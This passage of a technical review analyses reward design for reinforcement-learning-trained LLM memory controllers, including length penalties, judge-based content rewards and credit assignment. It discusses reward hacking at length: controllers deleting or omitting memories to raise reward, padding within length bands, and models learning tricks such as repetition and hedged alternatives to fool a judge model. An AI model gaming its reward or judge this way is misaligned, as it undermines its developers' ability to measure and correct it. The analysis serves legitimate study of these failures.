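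In the same experiments, each memory was used 4.86 times on average. At that rate, the tokens needed to write the summaries cancelled out the tokens saved by reading shorter text.

### Three length terms

Mem-α measures the final memory against the source:

r₃ = 1 − (memory length / source length)

The controller can increase its reward by summarising, merging duplicates, deleting entries or storing nothing. If the attempts in a GRPO group tie on everything else, the one with the shortest memory gets the highest advantage however small β is, as with a small format weight. *Fine-Mem* adopts the same term to encourage summarising over copying, though the SQuAD results suggest that a small weight does not ensure this.

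MemBuilder, whose reward multiplies task success by a length factor, compares the text that the controller adds in a session with what a stronger expert model stored for the same session. Shen and colleagues define ρ as the controller's token count divided by the expert's, separately for each type of memory. The penalty ℓ is zero if ρ lies between 0.5 and 1.3, or if the two counts differ by fewer than 200 tokens. Outside this band it rises in a straight line to 1. The task reward is then multiplied by

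1 − 0.8ℓ

The core profile follows a different rule. It can grow by up to 150 tokens per session without penalty, and growth of 400 tokens or more gets the full penalty.

MemReader limits the length of everything the model writes. Kang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MemReader*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model that reasons about each message, then stores it, holds it until more details arrive, searches older memories or ignores it. Besides rewards for format, choice of action and content, it receives

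r = 1 − L/L_max if L ≤ L_max, and −δ if L > L_max

where L is the number of characters in the output, including the reasoning, and δ is a fixed penalty. Kang and colleagues included the reasoning because long chains of thought led the model to speculate, and unsupported details then ended up in its memories.

An invented example shows how the terms treat two different conversations, each 2,000 tokens long. One contains 40 facts that take 20 tokens each to store, and the other is small talk with a single fact. MemBuilder's expert stores exactly those facts, all as one type of memory. For MemReader, the budget is 4,000 characters, the model uses 1,200 of them for reasoning, and each stored token takes four characters.

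| Conversation | What the controller stores | Mem-α: length reward at β = 0.05 | MemBuilder: multiplier | MemReader: length reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | All 40 facts | 0.0300 | 1 | −δ |
| Rich | 20 facts | 0.0400 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Rich | Nothing | 0.0500 | 0.2 | 0.70 |
| Nearly empty | The one fact | 0.0495 | 1 | 0.68 |
| Nearly empty | The fact and 180 tokens of small talk | 0.0450 | 1 | 0.50 |
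| Nearly empty | Nothing | 0.0500 | 1 | 0.70 |

Mem-α's length term always favours storing less, by the same amount per token in both conversations, so the reward relies on the questions to penalise losing any of the 40 facts. If the questions cover only half of the facts, dropping the other half raises the reward.

Of the three, only MemBuilder's penalises storing too little. Its band widens for a conversation with many facts, but only if the expert stored them. If the expert stored only 10 of a conversation's 40 facts, storing all 40 would give a ratio of 4. If that counts as far outside the band, a complete memory that answered every question would earn 0.2, while a memory inside the band that answered two of five would earn 0.4.

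The band is also loose enough that, in the example, the controller can drop 20 facts or add 180 tokens of small talk without a length penalty. Over 40 sessions, the average in LongMemEval, the small talk could reach 7,200 tokens for each type of memory, and MemBuilder does not limit the total size of the bank outside the core profile. The core profile does have length thresholds, but they do not vary with the conversation. A user who gives a long self-introduction may need 275 tokens of new profile. That is halfway between the thresholds, so the controller would lose 40% of its task reward.

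MemReader's fixed budget penalises the rich conversation most. Storing all 40 facts takes the output over the limit. Storing only half of them would bring it back under, as would keeping them all and cutting the reasoning from 1,200 characters to 400, and the penalty favours neither solution. The penalty is also the same for any output over the limit, so it doesn't encourage small reductions that leave the output too long. For the nearly empty conversation, ignoring everything earns the highest reward, even though this loses the one fact.

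### Whether stable length rules out gaming

Shen and colleagues report that MemBuilder's response length stayed stable throughout reinforcement learning while task reward rose. They take this to confirm that the length penalty prevented the model from gaming the reward with verbose output.

The stable curve shows that the responses did not grow steadily longer, but it is weaker evidence that the penalty prevented this growth. The model had already learned from expert examples, so it probably started near the expert's length. A run without the penalty would show whether the responses would otherwise have grown.

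A plot of response length also can't rule out other kinds of gaming. A controller could replace useful facts with phrases that a judge model scores highly, or keep repeating old entries, without changing the length of its responses. In two of MemBuilder's own examples, the trained model stores details the user never gave, which such a plot would not reveal. After a user mentions a Monet exhibition, the model stores the user's interest in impressionism and adds that the water lilies hang in the Musée de l'Orangerie in Paris, although MemBuilder's design excludes common knowledge. After a user describes a coffee recipe, the model adds a medium-fine grind and a circular pour. Shen and colleagues present both examples as improvements over the model before reinforcement learning. Two chosen examples can't establish that the reward encouraged these additions.

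Response length can also be a poor guide to the size of the memory bank, since a response may contain reasoning and instructions as well as stored text. In *CMI-Mem*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared a controller trained mainly on question answering with one that also earned reward for adding new information. The second controller's responses were only 39% as long during training, but its memory bank at evaluation was only 7% smaller (420,000 characters against 454,000). *CMI-Mem* combines a length penalty like MemBuilder's with separate penalties for adding the same content twice within a session or across sessions, a form of padding that a length band allows.

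### MemReader's token use after training

MemReader's results show that a length reward doesn't guarantee lower token use. The table compares the model after supervised training with the model after further GRPO training that included the character budget.

| Benchmark | Training | Tokens per extraction | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | Supervised | 784 | 77.33% |
| LoCoMo | GRPO | 1,950 | 81.42% |
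| LongMemEval | Supervised | 963 | 80.00% |
| LongMemEval | GRPO | 922 | 83.00% |

On LoCoMo, the GRPO model used about two and a half times as many tokens and gained 4.1 points of accuracy. On LongMemEval, it used 4% fewer tokens and gained 3 points. The accuracy gain on LoCoMo may justify the extra tokens, but it is hard to call that increase the compression Kang and colleagues wanted the term to encourage.

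The length reward counts characters that the model writes, whereas token consumption may also include prompts or search results. Kang and colleagues capped responses at 768 tokens during GRPO training, well below the 1,950 tokens measured on LoCoMo, so the two measures plausibly cover different text. If they do, more frequent searches of older memories could raise token use without making the stored entries longer. The model may also have stored more, since the share of required facts it extracted on HaluMem, a benchmark for errors in memory, rose from 93.6% to 96.6%. The main experiments include no GRPO run without the length reward, so it is unclear whether token use would otherwise have risen even further.

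### Penalising growth and testing for clutter

Fei and colleagues use a penalty that starts only after the bank has grown by a free allowance. They divide the growth of the bank, in tokens, by the length of the new chunk of conversation, and place the result on a scale x from 0 at the allowance to 1 at an upper limit. The penalty is

0.3 × (e^(3x) − 1) / (e³ − 1)

which rises slowly at first. Suppose that the allowance is 20% of the chunk and the limit 60%. A 1,000-token chunk can then add 200 tokens for free. Adding 400 costs 0.05, and adding 600 or more costs 0.3. Counting tokens instead of entries stops the controller from avoiding the penalty by making existing entries longer.

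Shrinking the memory bank earns no bonus, so a controller can't raise its reward just by deleting memories, as it can under Mem-α's ratio. It could still replace 300 tokens of old facts with 300 tokens of clutter, because the formula measures only net growth. A short message packed with facts can also exceed the allowance, which depends on the chunk's length, not its content.

Fei and colleagues test what the controller stores, as well as how much, by adding trap questions about material that does not belong in long-term memory, such as an assistant's generic encouragement. The right answer to a trap question is that the memory bank has no such record. Suppose a chunk has three ordinary questions and one trap, all weighted equally. Storing everything scores 0.75, storing nothing scores 0.25, and storing only the useful facts scores 1. Shortening the encouragement doesn't help, because the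 bank still contains a record of it.

The training data contain 8,599 traps for 57,616 chunks, with at most one per chunk, so about 85% of chunks have no trap. For those chunks, the growth penalty is the main restraint on clutter. Fei and colleagues leave tests of the penalty and the traps to future work. Their controller scored 7.8 points higher on average than the base model, but supervision from a larger model and several other changes to the reward could explain the gain.

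## Rewarding the content of memories directly

Most of what a controller stores never affects an answer. *Mem-T* (2026) notes that building a memory takes hundreds of steps, and that the quality of those steps makes no difference to most later questions. Even HaluMem, which targets memory errors, has only 3,467 questions for 14,948 annotated facts. A controller that garbles a fact nobody asks about loses no task reward. The answer model may also have guessed, so a right answer doesn't prove that the stored memories were good.

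Many designers therefore add a content reward, which scores the stored text, usually with a judge model. When the question was about the name of Andrew's newest dog, the attempts that deleted Buddy from memory earned the same reward as the one that kept him. A judge that compared the changed memory bank with the conversation could tell these attempts apart without a question about Buddy.

### What the judge compares the text with

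Content rewards differ mainly in what the judge receives besides the entry. It may get only a definition of a good entry, or it may get the source messages or a reference memory. Suppose Andrew greets Audrey, then says he has adopted a second dog and named it Scout for its adventurous spirit. The reference memory is "Andrew adopted a second dog, named Scout." The table gives the likely verdicts on five possible entries.

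| Stored entry | Definition only | Source messages | Reference memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew adopted a second dog, named Scout | accept | accept | accept |
| The memory has been updated | reject | reject | reject |
| Andrew adopted a cat | accept | reject | reject |
| Andrew greeted Audrey | accept | accept | reject |
| Andrew named Scout for the dog's adventurous spirit | accept | accept | reject or mark down |

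A judge that checks memory entries against the source messages catches false entries but not useless ones. Comparing entries with the expected memory instead catches both, but also penalises true details that the expected memory leaves out. The evaluation prompt in *AIM* (2026) therefore requires two scores, one for matching the expected memory and one for accuracy against the user's message.

In LazyMem, Yu and colleagues score the faithfulness of a memory entry separately from its usefulness. Their judge uses only the source messages to score faithfulness, and uses the correct answer and the reasoning behind it to score usefulness. It must give an entry with an invented detail zero for faithfulness, even if the detail leads to the right answer.

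*MemGym* (2026) replaces the general-purpose judge with a small reward model that predicts whether shortening an agent's memory would change its recorded action. This is much faster than rerunning the whole task. However, because the model measures a memory's effect on behaviour, it would not detect a false entry that leaves the action unchanged.

### Mem-α's validity check

Mem-α uses the narrowest check. Qwen3-32B, which also answers the questions, judges whether each operation is valid for its type of memory. Core memory fails if it is a placeholder, such as "Here we save the summary" with no summary. Episodic memory should describe an event and when it happened, and semantic memory should contain facts, definitions or instructions. None of the prompts includes a check for whether the entry is true, so a dated entry about Andrew's non-existent cat could pass.

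Wang and colleagues tested the reward by setting its weight γ to zero:

| Dataset | Untrained | Trained, γ = 0 | Trained, γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 0.338 | 0.701 | 0.786 |
| HotpotQA | 0.637 | 0.802 | 0.832 |
| PerLTQA | 0.557 | 0.652 | 0.659 |
| TREC-C | 0.416 | 0.423 | 0.666 |
| NLU | 0.381 | 0.542 | 0.658 |
| PubMed | 0.281 | 0.501 | 0.545 |
| BookSum | 0.130 | 0.183 | 0.187 |
| Published average | 0.389 | 0.543 | 0.642 |
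| Mean of the seven scores | 0.391 | 0.543 | 0.619 |

Removing the content reward lowers the average by 0.099 in the published figures and by 0.076 when the means are recalculated. Nearly half of the smaller drop comes from TREC-C, where training without the content reward achieved almost nothing. On longer, held-out texts, the average fell more, from 0.592 to 0.445.

The controller trained without the reward still scored about 0.15 above the untrained one, and it nearly matched the full system on PerLTQA and BookSum. Wang and colleagues therefore overstate the degradation when they call it catastrophic and say that the model failed to learn meaningful ways of building memory.

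One likely reason the content reward helps so much, even though it doesn't check whether entries are true, is that it rules out empty ones. On the labelled datasets, Mem-α's prompt tells the controller to summarise the classification rules, and "Here are some rules" passes the format check without recording any. Memory sizes fit this explanation: the NLU memory held 6.5K tokens with the content reward and 3.5K without it. The content reward may also help because it scores each step separately, whereas all the steps in an attempt share the same task reward. The ablation can't separate these two effects.

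The scores for γ = 0.1 are identical to the main results on every dataset, so the value of 1 that the paper also gives is almost certainly a mistake. With γ = 0.1, one invalid operation out of four lowers a step's reward by 0.025, as much as two or three wrong answers on SQuAD do. Wang and colleagues tried no other non-zero value, so the best value of γ is unknown.

Like Mem-α, *TRUSTMEM* (2026) combines a task reward with a check that new content is specific and not empty. It adds a verifier that scores whether each change to the memory is semantically safe.

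### MemReader's actions and judge

Kang and colleagues train MemReader with rewards based on format, length, agreement with reference actions, and the quality of the stored text. They include no task reward for answering later questions correctly.

Three of their examples from LoCoMo illustrate its four actions:

- Jon says that he is starting a dance studio because he loves dancing. The model searches older memories, then adds an entry with his plan and his reasons.
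- Evan mentions a trip to the Rockies, and Sam asks when he went. The model searches, finds nothing, and buffers the information until Evan gives the date.
- Audrey thanks Andrew for a hiking tip. The model searches, finds the tip already in memory, and ignores the message.

The reference actions come from a teacher model, Gemini-3-Flash-Preview, which used a real search tool while working through conversations. After filtering, Kang and colleagues had 7,000 examples for supervised training and 3,000 for reinforcement learning. They first trained Qwen3-4B to imitate the teacher.

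The action reward has three parts. The first compares the model's actions with the teacher's, turn by turn, until the shorter sequence ends. The second scores the final decision and contributes about half of the reward. The third subtracts a penalty if the model makes more or fewer writes and searches than the teacher. A wrong final write gets the heaviest penalty because it pollutes the memory directly.

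Kang and colleagues do not publish the weights, so the next table uses invented ones. In its example, the teacher searches memory and then adds an entry. A matching action scores 1, a wrong write scores −1 and any other mismatch scores −0.5. Each extra or missing write or search subtracts 0.5. The three parts of the reward have weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2.

| Model's actions | Turn by turn | Final decision | Counts | Action reward |
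|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, add | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Search, search, add | 0.25 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.48 |
| Add | −1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.10 |
| Search, buffer | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.28 |

The attempt that adds immediately gets only 0.10, even if it stores the same text as the first. This could easily happen with Jon's dance studio, because the search found that he was a banker who had lost his job, but the stored entry includes neither fact. The teacher was instructed to prefer searching whenever background might be missing, so the action reward trains the controller to do the same, whether or not the search improves the memory.

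A judge compares the new entry with a reference memory and scores it from 0 to 1 on each of correctness, completeness and absence of unsupported details. The content reward is the weighted average of these three scores. Kang and colleagues don't name the judge model.

The content reward applies only when the model writes an entry. Since the judge's scores are never negative, even a poor entry can earn some reward, while ignoring or buffering the message earns none. Suppose the content reward has a weight of 1 and a needless entry about small talk scores 0.4. Writing it then earns 0.4 more than ignoring the message, before the other rewards are counted. A faithful record of small talk could score higher, because it is correct and contains nothing invented. To discourage such entries, the action penalty and, to a lesser extent, the length term must outweigh this gain. But the penalty applies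 only when the teacher did not write an entry, so if the teacher stored the small talk, the action reward also favours storing it.

The judge also never checks buffered text. Evan said he had decided to repair and sell his old Prius, but the model wrote in the buffer that he "sold" it. The judge would score this error only if it reached a stored entry.

### The failed attempt with preference pairs

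Before GRPO, Kang and colleagues tried Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of outputs, one preferred to the other. DPO gives each output an implicit reward, which is positive if training has made the output more probable than it was under the starting model and negative if it has made it less probable. The loss for a pair is

−log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss depends only on the difference, so it can fall while both outputs become less probable. This is what happened. The loss dropped quickly, both rewards kept falling, the rejected one went below −30, and the gradients soon vanished.

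Kang and colleagues explain this by saying that both outputs in a pair are often partly reasonable and differ too subtly to give a stable signal. The fast-falling loss suggests a different explanation, because a low loss means that the model easily tells the two outputs apart. With rewards of −20 and −30, for example, the loss is about 0.00005, and almost no gradient remains. The model may have learned to distinguish the outputs by a superficial feature, such as length or phrasing, which would also leave the memories no better.

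GRPO avoided the problem by scoring eight attempts at the same input on all four rewards. The resulting model beat MemOS, an earlier memory system from the same company, by 2.7 points on LoCoMo and 5.2 points on LongMemEval. Compared with supervised training alone, GRPO helped most with questions that require combining facts, tracking changes or reasoning about time. For example, accuracy on LongMemEval's questions about updated knowledge rose from 85.8% to 91.0%.

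A much smaller MemReader model, with 0.6 billion parameters and only supervised training, beat MemOS by 0.9 and 2.4 points on the same benchmarks. Supervised training therefore accounts for a good part of the improvement over MemOS. No experiment removes the judge reward or the action reward, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

### Better extraction with worse answers

HaluMem tests the stored memories as well as the answers. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *HaluMem*, generated conversations for 20 simulated users and annotated the facts that a memory system should store or update. In the results that Kang and colleagues report, MemReader is far ahead on the memories and well behind on the answers:

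| Measure (%) | MemOS | MemReader 0.6B | MemReader 4B, supervised | MemReader 4B, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction recall | 74.07 | 88.40 | 93.56 | 96.57 |
| Accuracy of stored entries | 59.55 | 95.66 | 91.31 | 91.98 |
| False memory resistance | 44.94 | 33.84 | 18.24 | 19.18 |
| Correct updates | 62.11 | 82.69 | 90.78 | 94.55 |
| Correct answers | 67.23 | 59.48 | 56.30 | 56.99 |
| Wrong or invented answers | 15.17 | 28.38 | 28.44 | 28.67 |
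| Missing answers | 17.59 | 12.14 | 15.26 | 14.34 |

Kang and colleagues suggest that the answers also depend on how the system searches the memory and how the answer model behaves. These factors surely contribute, but at least three other explanations are possible.

MemReader's scores are not directly comparable with those of MemOS. The MemOS figures match those published by Chen and colleagues, who used GPT-4o to answer the questions and grade the results, while MemReader's evaluation used GPT-4.1-mini for both. A different grader could change the scores for extraction and updates as well as answers, so the sizes of MemReader's lead on the memories and its deficit on the answers are unreliable.

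This can't explain the differences among the MemReader models, which share an answer model and grader. GRPO raised recall by 3.0 points and correct updates by 3.8, but it raised correct answers by only 0.7 points, or about 24 questions. The 0.6B model recalled fewer facts than either 4B model but answered more questions correctly.

The second explanation is that MemReader stores false statements made by the assistant. HaluMem includes 2,648 distractors, which are false details that the assistant mentions and the user doesn't confirm. For instance, the assistant might mention a cat that Andrew doesn't have, and Andrew might not correct it. False memory resistance is the share of distractors that the system leaves out, so a higher score is better. Kang and colleagues' table marks lower as better, which makes one of MemReader's weakest results look like a strength. The GRPO model stored about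 81% of the distractors and MemOS about 55%, although the change of grader affects this comparison too.

The model may have learned this from its teacher, whose prompt included the instruction "Do not distinguish between the user or the assistant". The 0.6B model's prompt allows facts from the assistant only if the user acknowledged or responded to them, and that model resisted more of the distractors. The two models differ in other ways, so this does not prove the prompt was the cause. But the supervised 4B model's score was already as low as 18%, so GRPO did not cause the weakness, though it also did not correct it.

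The other extraction measures can hide the problem. An entry counts as accurate if anything in the dialogue supports it, even a false statement by the assistant. Recall measures only whether the expected facts are present, so extra entries don't lower it. A system that stores nearly everything can therefore score well on both. As one would expect, MemReader leaves fewer questions unanswered than MemOS but gets many more wrong. False entries could easily mislead the answer model on the 46% of HaluMem's questions that either ask about something the user never mentioned or contain a false premise. A breakdown of MemReader's answers by question type would test this, but the paper doesn't give one.

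A third possibility is that old facts remain in the bank beside the new ones. MemReader has no delete action, and Kang and colleagues list memory editing as future work. But only 180 questions are directly about changes, too few to account for a 10-point gap by themselves.

The stored distractors seem to be the best-supported explanation for the differences among the MemReader models. They also show the risk of leaving out the task reward, because without it the training signal does not reflect the wrong answers these entries cause.

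### How models exploit a judge

The clearest evidence on reward gaming comes from a related task, predicting the next reply in everyday conversations. Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to do this in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*. A second copy of the same model scored each generated reply on how similar its meaning was to the real reply and whether it included all the information. These criteria closely resemble the correctness and completeness that MemReader rewards.

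During GRPO training, the reward rose to about 1.4 out of 2 for a model that replied directly and about 1.8 for one that reasoned first, but both models became worse at predicting the real replies. The average log-probability of a real reply fell from −3.56 before training to −4.4 for the direct model and −10.2 for the reasoning model. Two people compared 100 replies from each model with the real ones. The untrained model won 36.5% of these comparisons, and the two judge-trained models won none.

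The models had learned to write very long replies, repeat recent turns word for word, restate details needlessly, ask superfluous questions and offer alternative replies in parentheses. Gandhi and colleagues blocked some of these tricks with filters and a length reward, but the models learned others. All the tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger judge that was too expensive to use in training. Nobody trained a model against that judge, so it may have weaknesses that such training would expose.

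Testing the judge beforehand had not revealed the problem. On a sample of 100, the judge's scores correlated above 0.5 with those of Claude Opus 4.5, whose scores in turn correlated above 0.5 with people's. But such a test covers only the kinds of reply in the sample, and training moves the model towards replies that the judge overrates.

A memory controller could use similar tricks. It could store "Andrew lives near the beach (or the mountains)" and get credit for whichever is right. It could also copy whole messages, since a copy neither omits nor invents anything. Only the length term would discourage this. Such tricks may be easier to detect here, because facts in a memory are easier to check than the naturalness of a reply, and Mem-α's judge has eight times as many parameters as its controller. Neither Mem-α nor MemReader reports a test for this kind of gaming, so its extent in memory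 training is unknown.

GRPO can magnify a slight bias in the judge, just as it magnifies a small format reward. If the attempts in a group tie on everything else, a slightly higher score for the phrase "confirmed by the user" decides the whole update. Random errors by the judge tend to cancel out because they favour different wordings each time, but a consistent bias towards one phrase accumulates over updates.

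### When a content reward is worth its cost

A content reward is easiest to justify when the check is simple and there are few questions. Mem-α's judge checks for placeholders and missing dates, which are hard to misjudge, and the ablation suggests a worthwhile gain. The main drawback is the extra computation, since eight attempts at a ten-chunk text need at least 80 judgements if every chunk triggers an operation.

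The case for rewarding content directly is weaker when the judge has to decide what is worth storing, because that depends on future questions, which the judge or teacher can only guess. A task reward at least tests the choice of what to store on some questions. It seems safer to use the content reward to check whether memories are true, given the source messages, and to leave usefulness mostly to the task reward.

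A stronger judge helps, but its scores still need independent checks. In *From Facts to Insights*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4B model to build memories for role-playing agents, using GPT-5.1 to judge the agents' replies in both training and evaluation. On 200 queries, the judge's scores correlated at 0.82 and 0.84 with those of two people, good evidence that it tracks human opinion. Reinforcement learning raised the model's average score by only 0.01 over supervised training, so there is little sign that the model learned to game the judge.

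Zhang and colleagues' other check is less convincing. They report more than 99% agreement between two judges, GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Pro, but this measures how close the judges' average scores are. A judge that gave every reply 4 out of 5 would reach about 95% agreement on one of the systems they tested.

Independent evidence matters even when nobody trains the model's weights. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) studies agents that grade their own past attempts and reuse the ones with high grades. If an agent gives a wrong solution a good grade, it may later copy that solution. The proposed remedy is to lower the grade when a second signal indicates that it is inflated, using a signal whose errors are less correlated with those of the first. For a trained controller, people could provide such a signal by comparing a sample of memory entries with the original conversations.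 A judge that relies on the teacher's reference memories would be less suitable because it will tend to approve the teacher's mistakes.

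## Assigning credit to individual memory operations

A content reward can score an entry as soon as the controller writes it, but a task reward arrives only after the agent answers a question. By then the controller may have changed the memory bank hundreds of times. The trainer must then work out which of those operations caused the result, a problem called credit assignment.

Suppose Andrew mentions in session 3 that Buddy is allergic to chicken, and in session 20 that Buddy has a new vet, Dr Lee. After session 30, the program prompts for the food Buddy should avoid. The invented group below contains four attempts at processing the whole conversation. GRPO gives every operation in an attempt the same advantage.

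| Attempt | Session 3 | Session 20 | Answer | Advantage of every operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Saves the allergy | Adds Dr Lee, keeps Buddy's entry | right | +1.73 |
| B | Saves the allergy | Replaces Buddy's entry with Dr Lee | wrong | −0.58 |
| C | Ignores the allergy | Adds Dr Lee, keeps Buddy's entry | wrong | −0.58 |
| D | Ignores the allergy | Replaces Buddy's entry with Dr Lee | wrong | −0.58 |

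Attempt B correctly saved the allergy, but that operation gets the same −0.58 as the one that erased it. Attempt C's correct handling of the news about the vet also gets −0.58. If attempt A happened to store a greeting twice in session 12, training reinforces the duplicate with +1.73.

These errors are mostly noise. Across the four attempts, saving the allergy gets an average advantage of +0.58 and ignoring it gets −0.58, so on average training favours saving it. Over many groups, the duplicate greeting should appear in failed attempts about as often as in successful ones, so its advantages should cancel out. But averaging out the noise takes more groups when more operations share a reward, and each group requires several passes through the whole conversation.

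Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Memory*, assign credit in this way. Their agent, AgeMem, can add, update and delete entries in a memory bank. It can also retrieve entries into its context window, summarise parts of the context and filter parts out. In each training episode, the agent first chats about some facts and may store them. The program then clears the context, sends distracting messages and finally asks a question. The trainer computes one advantage A_T from the final reward and copies it to every earlier step:

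A_t = A_T for every step t

Yu and colleagues call this step-wise GRPO, although no step gets its own signal. Training with the shared reward raised the average score over five benchmarks from 33.4 to 42.0 with Qwen2.5-7B, and from 45.6 to 54.3 with Qwen3-4B. However, the episodes are short. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts, the trained 7B agent made about five memory calls per episode, so each call shared its reward with only a few others. Deletions remained rare, at 0.08 per episode, so the agent had few examples from which to learn when deleting is a mistake.

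AgeMem adds terms for the quality of stored memories and for context management to the task reward. With these terms, the judge score on HotpotQA was 0.544, compared with 0.509 for the task reward alone. But all the terms are combined into one total, so an agent that stores a useful fact and later deletes it gets a single reward for both actions.

### Questions after every session

Shen and colleagues shorten the delay between an operation and its reward. Before they train MemBuilder's controller by reinforcement learning, Claude 4.5 Opus writes five questions with answers for each session. They give it the session and the 20 most similar entries from the existing memory bank, so some questions test the new material and others connect it with older memories. During training, the controller processes each session eight times, and GPT-4.1-mini answers the questions using each resulting memory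 bank. The share of correct answers is the task reward, which MemBuilder combines with its format gate and length penalty.

In the example, a question about Buddy's diet straight after session 20 would distinguish an attempt that replaced his entry from one that kept it, before ten more sessions of operations could obscure the difference. The eight attempts also appear to start from the same bank, prepared in advance, which makes the comparison fair. However, the controller doesn't practise on a bank that contains its own earlier mistakes, although it will have to work with one in use.

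Shen and colleagues give an example of this kind of overwriting. A user who used to make coffee in a French press describes a new pour-over method. The controller replaced the old routine after supervised training, but after reinforcement learning it kept the old routine and stored the new one separately. Shen and colleagues credit the questions for this change, though a single chosen example can't establish the cause.

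Shen and colleagues also tested training with questions after fewer sessions. Accuracy on LoCoMo was 84.23% with questions after every session, and it fell steadily as they removed the task reward from more sessions at random. With questions after one session in eight, it was 80.92%, below the 81.74% from supervised training alone. They conclude that sparse rewards explain the limited gains of earlier systems, which gave rewards only at the end of a conversation.

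The experiment only weakly supports that conclusion, because it varies the number of task rewards and not their delay. Each remaining question still comes straight after the session it tests. When only one session in eight had a question, about 300 of the 2,400 training sessions had a task reward. The number of training epochs stayed the same, so the controller had much less task feedback to learn from. The other sessions still trained it on format and length. When all the outputs in a group from one of those sessions are valid, small differences in length can determine the whole update, which may have done some harm.

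The shortfall against supervised training is also small, about 16 of LoCoMo's 1,986 questions, and could be due to chance. The 3.3-point drop from the full version is better evidence that frequent questions help.

Writing questions from the current session can also assign credit wrongly. The question writer sees an old entry only if it resembles the new session. If session 20 were about Andrew's job, and the controller rewrote his profile and dropped Buddy's allergy, the five questions would probably not mention Buddy, and the controller would lose no reward for the deletion. Every session also gets five questions, even if it contains little, so a session of small talk can produce questions about small talk and reward the controller for storing it. Shen and colleagues report neither failure, and MemBuilder's good results on whole conversations suggest that old facts usually survive.

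In a sample of 100 questions, people judged 92 of the reference answers correct, and six of the eight errors involved dates. At that rate, about a third of sessions have at least one wrong reference answer. GRPO limits the damage, because a wrong reference answer doesn't affect the comparison between the eight attempts if all of them are marked wrong. A wrong reference answer does harm when one attempt stores the same wrong date and earns a reward.

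### Extra weight for the memory type retrieved most

Even with questions after every session, all the operations in a session share one reward. MemBuilder's controller writes to four types of memory, and an attempt may record events well but miss a routine. Shen and colleagues try to separate these contributions by counting which type the answer model's searches return most often. The trainer multiplies the update for that type by a weight α and leaves the others unchanged:

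weight = α for the type retrieved most, and 1 for the others

The core profile always has a weight of 1, because the answer model sees it without a search.

Shen and colleagues tried weights of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 on a reduced set of 10 training dialogues. Accuracy on LoCoMo rose from 82.82% with no extra weight to 84.04% with a weight of 4, a gain of about 24 questions, and fell with larger weights. The gain may slightly overstate the benefit, because they chose the best of the five settings by its score on the benchmark they report.

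Human annotators also found that the most retrieved memory type held the information needed for the answer in 95 of 100 questions. In two others the answer relied on a different type, and in three the controller had not stored the information. This supports using the retrieval count to identify which type an answer relied on. But the annotators considered one question at a time, whereas training picks one type based on all the questions about a session.

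The count is less useful for identifying what went wrong. Suppose four questions are about events and one is about a morning routine. An attempt that records the events but omits the routine scores 0.8 while the other attempts score 1, so its advantage is negative. The weight changes the size of an update but not its direction. Events are the type retrieved most, so with a weight of 4 the trainer discourages the correct event entries four times as strongly as the omission of the routine.

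The controller may also neglect rarely retrieved types. With four types and no extra weighting, each has 25% of the total weight. At α = 4, the favoured type has 57% and each of the others has 14%. If users mention events much more often than routines, the controller will learn mostly about events, although forgetting a routine could matter just as much to a user who asks about it.

MemBuilder's behaviour gives only a weak hint of such neglect. By the end of training, the controller had stopped updating procedural memories and was updating events and facts more often. Shen and colleagues suggest that routines are better kept as separate entries, which is plausible. Testing for neglect would require comparing the accuracy for each type of memory with and without the weight.

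### Repeating a session from the same memory bank

When attempts run through a whole conversation, their banks drift apart. In the opening example, adding Dr Lee carefully leads to a right answer in attempt A and a wrong one in attempt C, purely because of what each did in session 3. In *Memory-R2*, Yan and colleagues call such comparisons unfair and supplement them with a fairer one:

1. The controller makes 16 attempts at the whole conversation.
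2. The trainer selects each session for repetition with a probability of 0.5.
3. For a selected session, it takes the bank that one of the attempts had just before that session, and the controller processes the session four times from there.
4. GRPO compares these four results only with one another.

An appendix calls the repeated units turns, but the formulas repeat whole sessions. Both comparisons use Q_t, the questions whose evidence lies in session t:

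- reward from a whole attempt = score(bank after the last session, Q_t)
- reward from a repetition = score(bank after session t, Q_t)

The score is the average F1, minus a penalty if the memory bank exceeds a size limit. Operations from the whole attempts receive advantages based on the first reward, and those from the repetitions receive advantages based on the second. For a conversation of 32 sessions, the 16 attempts process 512 sessions and the repetitions add about 64, so the extra computation is modest.

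Yan and colleagues removed several parts of the training method, one after another. The last column of the table shows what share of the dialogue turns needed for the answers have no entry in the memory bank.

| Training | F1 | Judge | Evidence missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 49.67 | 87.10 | 6.7% |
| Plain GRPO, without repeated sessions | 46.62 | 82.76 | 10.2% |
| Each token weighted equally, so long outputs count for more | 43.53 | 77.20 | 8.3% |
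| No gradual increase in conversation length | 24.12 | 45.99 | 46.5% |

The full method beat plain GRPO by 3.1 F1 points. Its F1 had a standard deviation of 0.6 points over three runs, so the difference is unlikely to be chance. Some of the gain may come from matching questions to sessions, if plain GRPO used one reward for the whole conversation.

Conversation length mattered far more. Yan and colleagues normally train on conversations of 8 sessions, then 16, then 32. When they started with 32, F1 on the validation conversation peaked at 0.47 and then fell to 0.27. Starting with short conversations eases the credit problem, because fewer operations share each reward and early mistakes carry over into fewer later sessions.

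The third row concerns how credit divides between long and short outputs. The extractor and the controller share one model, and GRPO normally sums the loss over tokens, so a 400-token output has ten times the influence of a 40-token one. Averaging the loss within each output first gives both the same influence.

Matching questions to sessions can penalise the wrong session. The evidence for the question about Buddy's allergy is in session 3. If the controller records the allergy correctly there but overwrites it in session 20, the wrong answer lowers the reward for session 3. The reward for session 20 depends on the questions about session 20, whose answers are still in the bank. Repeating session 20 doesn't help, because the trainer scores the repetitions with the same questions. The rewards penalise the overwrite only if a question needs evidence from both sessions.

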